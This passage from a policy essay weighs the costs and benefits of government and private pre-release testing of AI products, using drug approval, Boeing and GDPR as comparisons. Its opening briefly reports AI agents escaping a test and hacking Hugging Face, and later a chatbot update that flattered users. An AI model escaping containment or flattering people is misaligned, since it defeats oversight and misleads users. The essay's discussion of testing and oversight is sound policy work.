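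The office's powers also begin rather late for a pre-release tester, because the AI Act generally exempts testing that a company does before it releases a model. According to the same New York Times article, it was therefore unclear whether the office could act when OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face.

### Who checks for image abuse and emotional dependence

None of these bodies appears to test routinely for image abuse or emotional dependence before a release. The American centre prioritises "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The centre signed its agreement with xAI four months after the Grok scandal, but the announcement doesn't mention images.

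The British institute comes closest. It studies how AI could influence people and reduce their autonomy, and has run large experiments on persuasion. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that a third of British adults surveyed had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year. In February 2025 the government gave it a criminal-misuse team, whose work includes AI-made images of child abuse. This research is useful, but a company can launch a companion app or an image editor in Britain without the institute having examined it.

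In Europe, this work is divided between two European Commission enforcement teams. The Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface, whose analysis Uuk summarises, thinks this is the main law for risks to children from ChatGPT's design, while the AI Act covers the underlying model. She wants the two teams to share their risk assessments. That would help, because the officials responsible for children's use of ChatGPT aren't the ones who evaluate models.

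A government that wanted these tests would need different staff, such as child psychiatrists, who may be better able than malware experts to judge whether a chatbot is isolating a 14-year-old. For image abuse, Britain could build on Ofcom, which planned its own tests of Grok on X after the scandal, and on the Internet Watch Foundation, which ministers could authorise to test for illegal material. The tests needn't be expensive, since a few dozen attempts will usually expose an image editor that often undresses strangers.

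### Private evaluators and their clients

Governments could leave much of the testing to private evaluators, as they leave company accounts to accountants. Britain already has firms such as Apollo Research and Faculty AI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that its AI assurance industry has created 12,500 jobs and adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy. They also cite a government estimate that it could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030, which would require very rapid growth. "Assurance" includes a great deal of ordinary business auditing, so the jobs figure doesn't show that thousands of people are ready to test a new video generator.

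The obvious difficulty is that evaluators work for the companies they evaluate. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, told CalMatters that evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". The article, which Lost Coast Outpost republished as *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), describes two laws that Governor Newsom signed in September. One sets standards for "independent verification organizations", which would employ evaluators, and the other creates the register of AI auditors that Adam's Law relies on.

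Newsom also asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether the most powerful developers should have to let evaluators work inside the company. An embedded evaluator could read internal documents and try early versions of a model, so a short gap between finishing the model and launching it would matter less. But after a year in the same office, evaluators may start to see problems the way the company does. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California needs a stronger evaluation industry whichever design it picks, because its law on advanced models relies on outsiders being able to check what companies disclose.

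The best evidence on fixing this conflict of interest comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors*, ran a two-year experiment in which some factories got a randomly assigned auditor instead. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories assigned to them polluted less.

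A state with a register of AI auditors could copy most of this by collecting a fee from each company and choosing the auditor itself. Repeating the measurements would be harder, because two auditors could disagree in good faith about whether a chatbot encourages dependence, while two inspectors with working instruments should get nearly the same reading from a chimney. The method should work better for image editors, where a second tester can upload the same photograph and check whether the editor removes the person's clothes.

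### What drug approval costs and saves

Medicines offer the longest record of what approval costs. Since 1938, American law had required companies to show that a new drug was safe. Amendments in 1962 also required proof that it worked and removed the time limit on the FDA's decision. The economist Sam Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that the number of new drugs then fell from about 40 a year to about 16. He calculated that patients lost as much as if all their medicines had been taxed at 5% to 10%, because they lost more from useful drugs being delayed or never sold than they saved on useless ones.

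Critics have raised two serious objections. The first is that new drugs were becoming rarer anyway. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s, but also about threefold in Britain, which had not adopted the American rules. The second is that Peltzman judged drugs largely by how well they sold, and doctors can keep prescribing a drug that doesn't work. After the FDA had experts review about 3,400 products it had approved on safety alone, it classed more than 1,000 as ineffective.

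Peltzman's study is also limited as evidence against safety tests, because it measured the effect of requiring proof that drugs were effective when a safety check already existed. Nobody is proposing that image generators be proven useful. Under the older law, which required only the safety check, an FDA reviewer named Frances Kelsey had kept thalidomide off the American market. The sedative caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children elsewhere.

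From 1992, drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers and make decisions faster. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that earlier access to drugs saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs that later proved unsafe took away at most about 56,000. But the fees came with deadlines, and *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems afterwards. FDA staff disputed the paper's data.

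The two findings are compatible, because hiring more reviewers can speed up decisions without making them worse, even if a deadline may lead a tired reviewer to approve an application. An AI testing body could also charge fees. American drug companies pay more than $4 million for a full application. OpenAI could easily afford that but a ten-person start-up could not, so the fee would have to depend on the company's size.

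Unlike a chatbot, an approved pill stays chemically the same after it goes on sale, so its trial results still apply. The FDA aims to decide a standard drug application in about ten months, and a chatbot updated weekly would change more than 40 times in that period. The FDA has faced this problem with AI in medical devices, and now lets a manufacturer get advance approval for a described set of future changes, along with the tests each one must pass. That could work for a chatbot whose developer wants to update its knowledge every week, but it wouldn't cover an unforeseen feature like Grok's image editing.

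Delaying most generative systems also does less harm than delaying drugs. A patient may die during a year's wait for a cancer drug, but people waiting two weeks for a better video generator can usually use an existing one. An update that fixes a chatbot's replies to suicidal users is an exception, and a sensible scheme would allow its release immediately.

### What went wrong with the Boeing 737 MAX

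Aviation shows what can happen when a regulator leaves too much to the manufacturer. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases, a false reading from one sensor led a program called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had approved the aircraft, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf, and it had delegated much of the work on this aircraft to Boeing. Boeing first designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres, then gave it more power over the tail and let it act at low speeds. FAA officials who needed to know about the change didn't learn of it. A committee of the US House of Representatives concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information and that the FAA had supervised it badly. In a 2016 Boeing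 survey, 39% of respondents who did certification work for the FAA reported undue pressure.

This counts most against a scheme in which the company assesses its own product and the regulator rarely checks. A similar arrangement produced X's three risk reports, which left out Grok. The same evidence also shows that approval gives little protection if the official who signs it relies on an outdated description of the product.

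The FAA has delegated work to manufacturers' employees for decades, and flying became much safer during that time. Delegation seems to work when the regulator has engineers who can challenge the company's, and when the company has to report changes.

The Boeing 737 MAX took about five years to certify, and software that changes every week can't go through a process that long. AI regulators also lack the investigations and groundings that keep aviation safe between certifications. Everyone notices an air crash, investigators recover the flight recorder, and authorities can ground every aircraft of the type, as the United States did with the MAX for 20 months. When a chatbot talks a lonely teenager out of seeing his friends, there is usually no investigation, and the company holds the only recording of the conversation.

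### What compliance costs, and who can afford it

The cost of a test is trivial for a large developer with billions in revenue, which would worry much more about the delay. IFP puts the full annual cost of a technical government employee at about $350,000. A test that kept ten such people busy for three weeks would therefore cost about $200,000 in staff time.

Compliance is harder for small companies, though estimates of its cost vary widely. In 2021 the European Commission predicted that the supplier of a typical high-risk system, worth about €170,000, would spend €6,000 to €7,000 to meet the AI Act's rules and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification, or 5% to 9% of the system's value in total. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the law, put the cost for a small business at up to €400,000.

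Most of the gap depends on whether the company already has a quality management system, meaning procedures for documenting and checking its work. The study behind the Commission's figures estimated that creating one would cost €193,000 to €330,000, and running it another €71,400 a year. A medical-software firm probably has one already, but three students with a companion app don't. Researchers who had worked on that study complained that the think tank had presented the worst case as typical. Both estimates are for the rules on high-risk uses, which don't cover most image generators and chatbots, so they are only a rough guide.

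A fixed testing cost favours large companies, whatever the amount. A bill of €300,000 is 3% of turnover for a company that takes in €10 million a year, but 0.003% for one that takes in €10 billion. Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, gives some idea of the consequences. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the law took effect, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Some of the lost apps had little value, and the GDPR isn't a testing law, but the study suggests that a rule can remove many small products without banning them.

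### Products that reached Europe late

Google and Apple have also held AI products back from the EU, as Meta did with an image-capable model. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but not in the EU until July. Ireland's data-protection regulator had said in June that it hadn't yet seen Google's assessment of the privacy risks, and Google added new information and controls for users before the EU launch. Apple announced in June 2024 that it would withhold its Apple Intelligence features from the EU, blaming EU competition law. The features reached European iPhones about five months after American ones.

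These delays are a real drawback of regulation, but they arose under privacy and competition laws, and none of the products was waiting for a safety test. Bard was the closest case, because the regulator wanted to see a risk assessment first, and that delay led to somewhat better controls for users.

Italy's privacy regulator had ChatGPT blocked for about four weeks in the spring of 2023, which allowed a rare measurement of what people lose when a product is withdrawn. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed more than 8,000 software developers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools for getting round blocks rose in Italy. So a sudden withdrawal hurts people who rely on a product, but many find a way round it within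 days. That reduces what people lose from a delay, but it also means that a national rule protects fewer people than it appears to. Delaying a product that nobody has used yet should be less disruptive than taking one away.

### When a test is worth its cost

A test before release pays for itself when:

chance that it catches a serious fault × harm avoided > cost of the test + benefit lost to delay

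The chance of catching a fault is the chance that the system has one multiplied by the chance that the test finds it. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| | Minor chatbot update | New image editor for a mass audience |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious fault | 0.1% | 20% |
| Chance that the test finds it | 50% | 90% |
| Harm avoided if it does | £2 million | £50 million |
| Expected harm avoided | £1,000 | £9 million |
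| Cost of the test | £100,000 | £200,000 |
| Benefit lost in a two-week delay | £100,000 | £2 million |
| Result | loses £199,000 | gains £6.8 million |

Testing the image editor would still be worthwhile even if the delay lasted eight weeks. The £50 million could represent £500 of harm to each of 100,000 people, and if £500 is too low for a fake nude, the case for testing is stronger. Testing the minor update would not be worthwhile on any plausible valuation of the harm.

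If the company can instead test the update by rerunning its automated questions overnight for £500, without delaying anything, the test is worth doing even for an expected benefit of £1,000. A law could reasonably require this cheaper test for every update and reserve the two-week examination for major features.

It is hard to know which updates are minor. The April 2025 update that made OpenAI's chatbot flatter its users looked routine, but it reached an enormous audience. Suppose an update like that has a 1% chance of a serious fault that would do £200 million of harm. A test that looks for the right fault and finds it half the time would prevent £1 million of harm on average, five times the £200,000 cost in the first column. Regulators should therefore consider the size of the audience when deciding which changes are major, even if a change seems small.

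A company would calculate this differently, because it pays for the test and loses sales during the delay, while other people suffer most of the harm. If the maker of the image editor expected to pay for only a tenth of the harm it caused, the test would save it £900,000 on average. If the delay cost the company the full £2 million, it would lose money by testing, although skipping the test would leave the public £6.8 million worse off.
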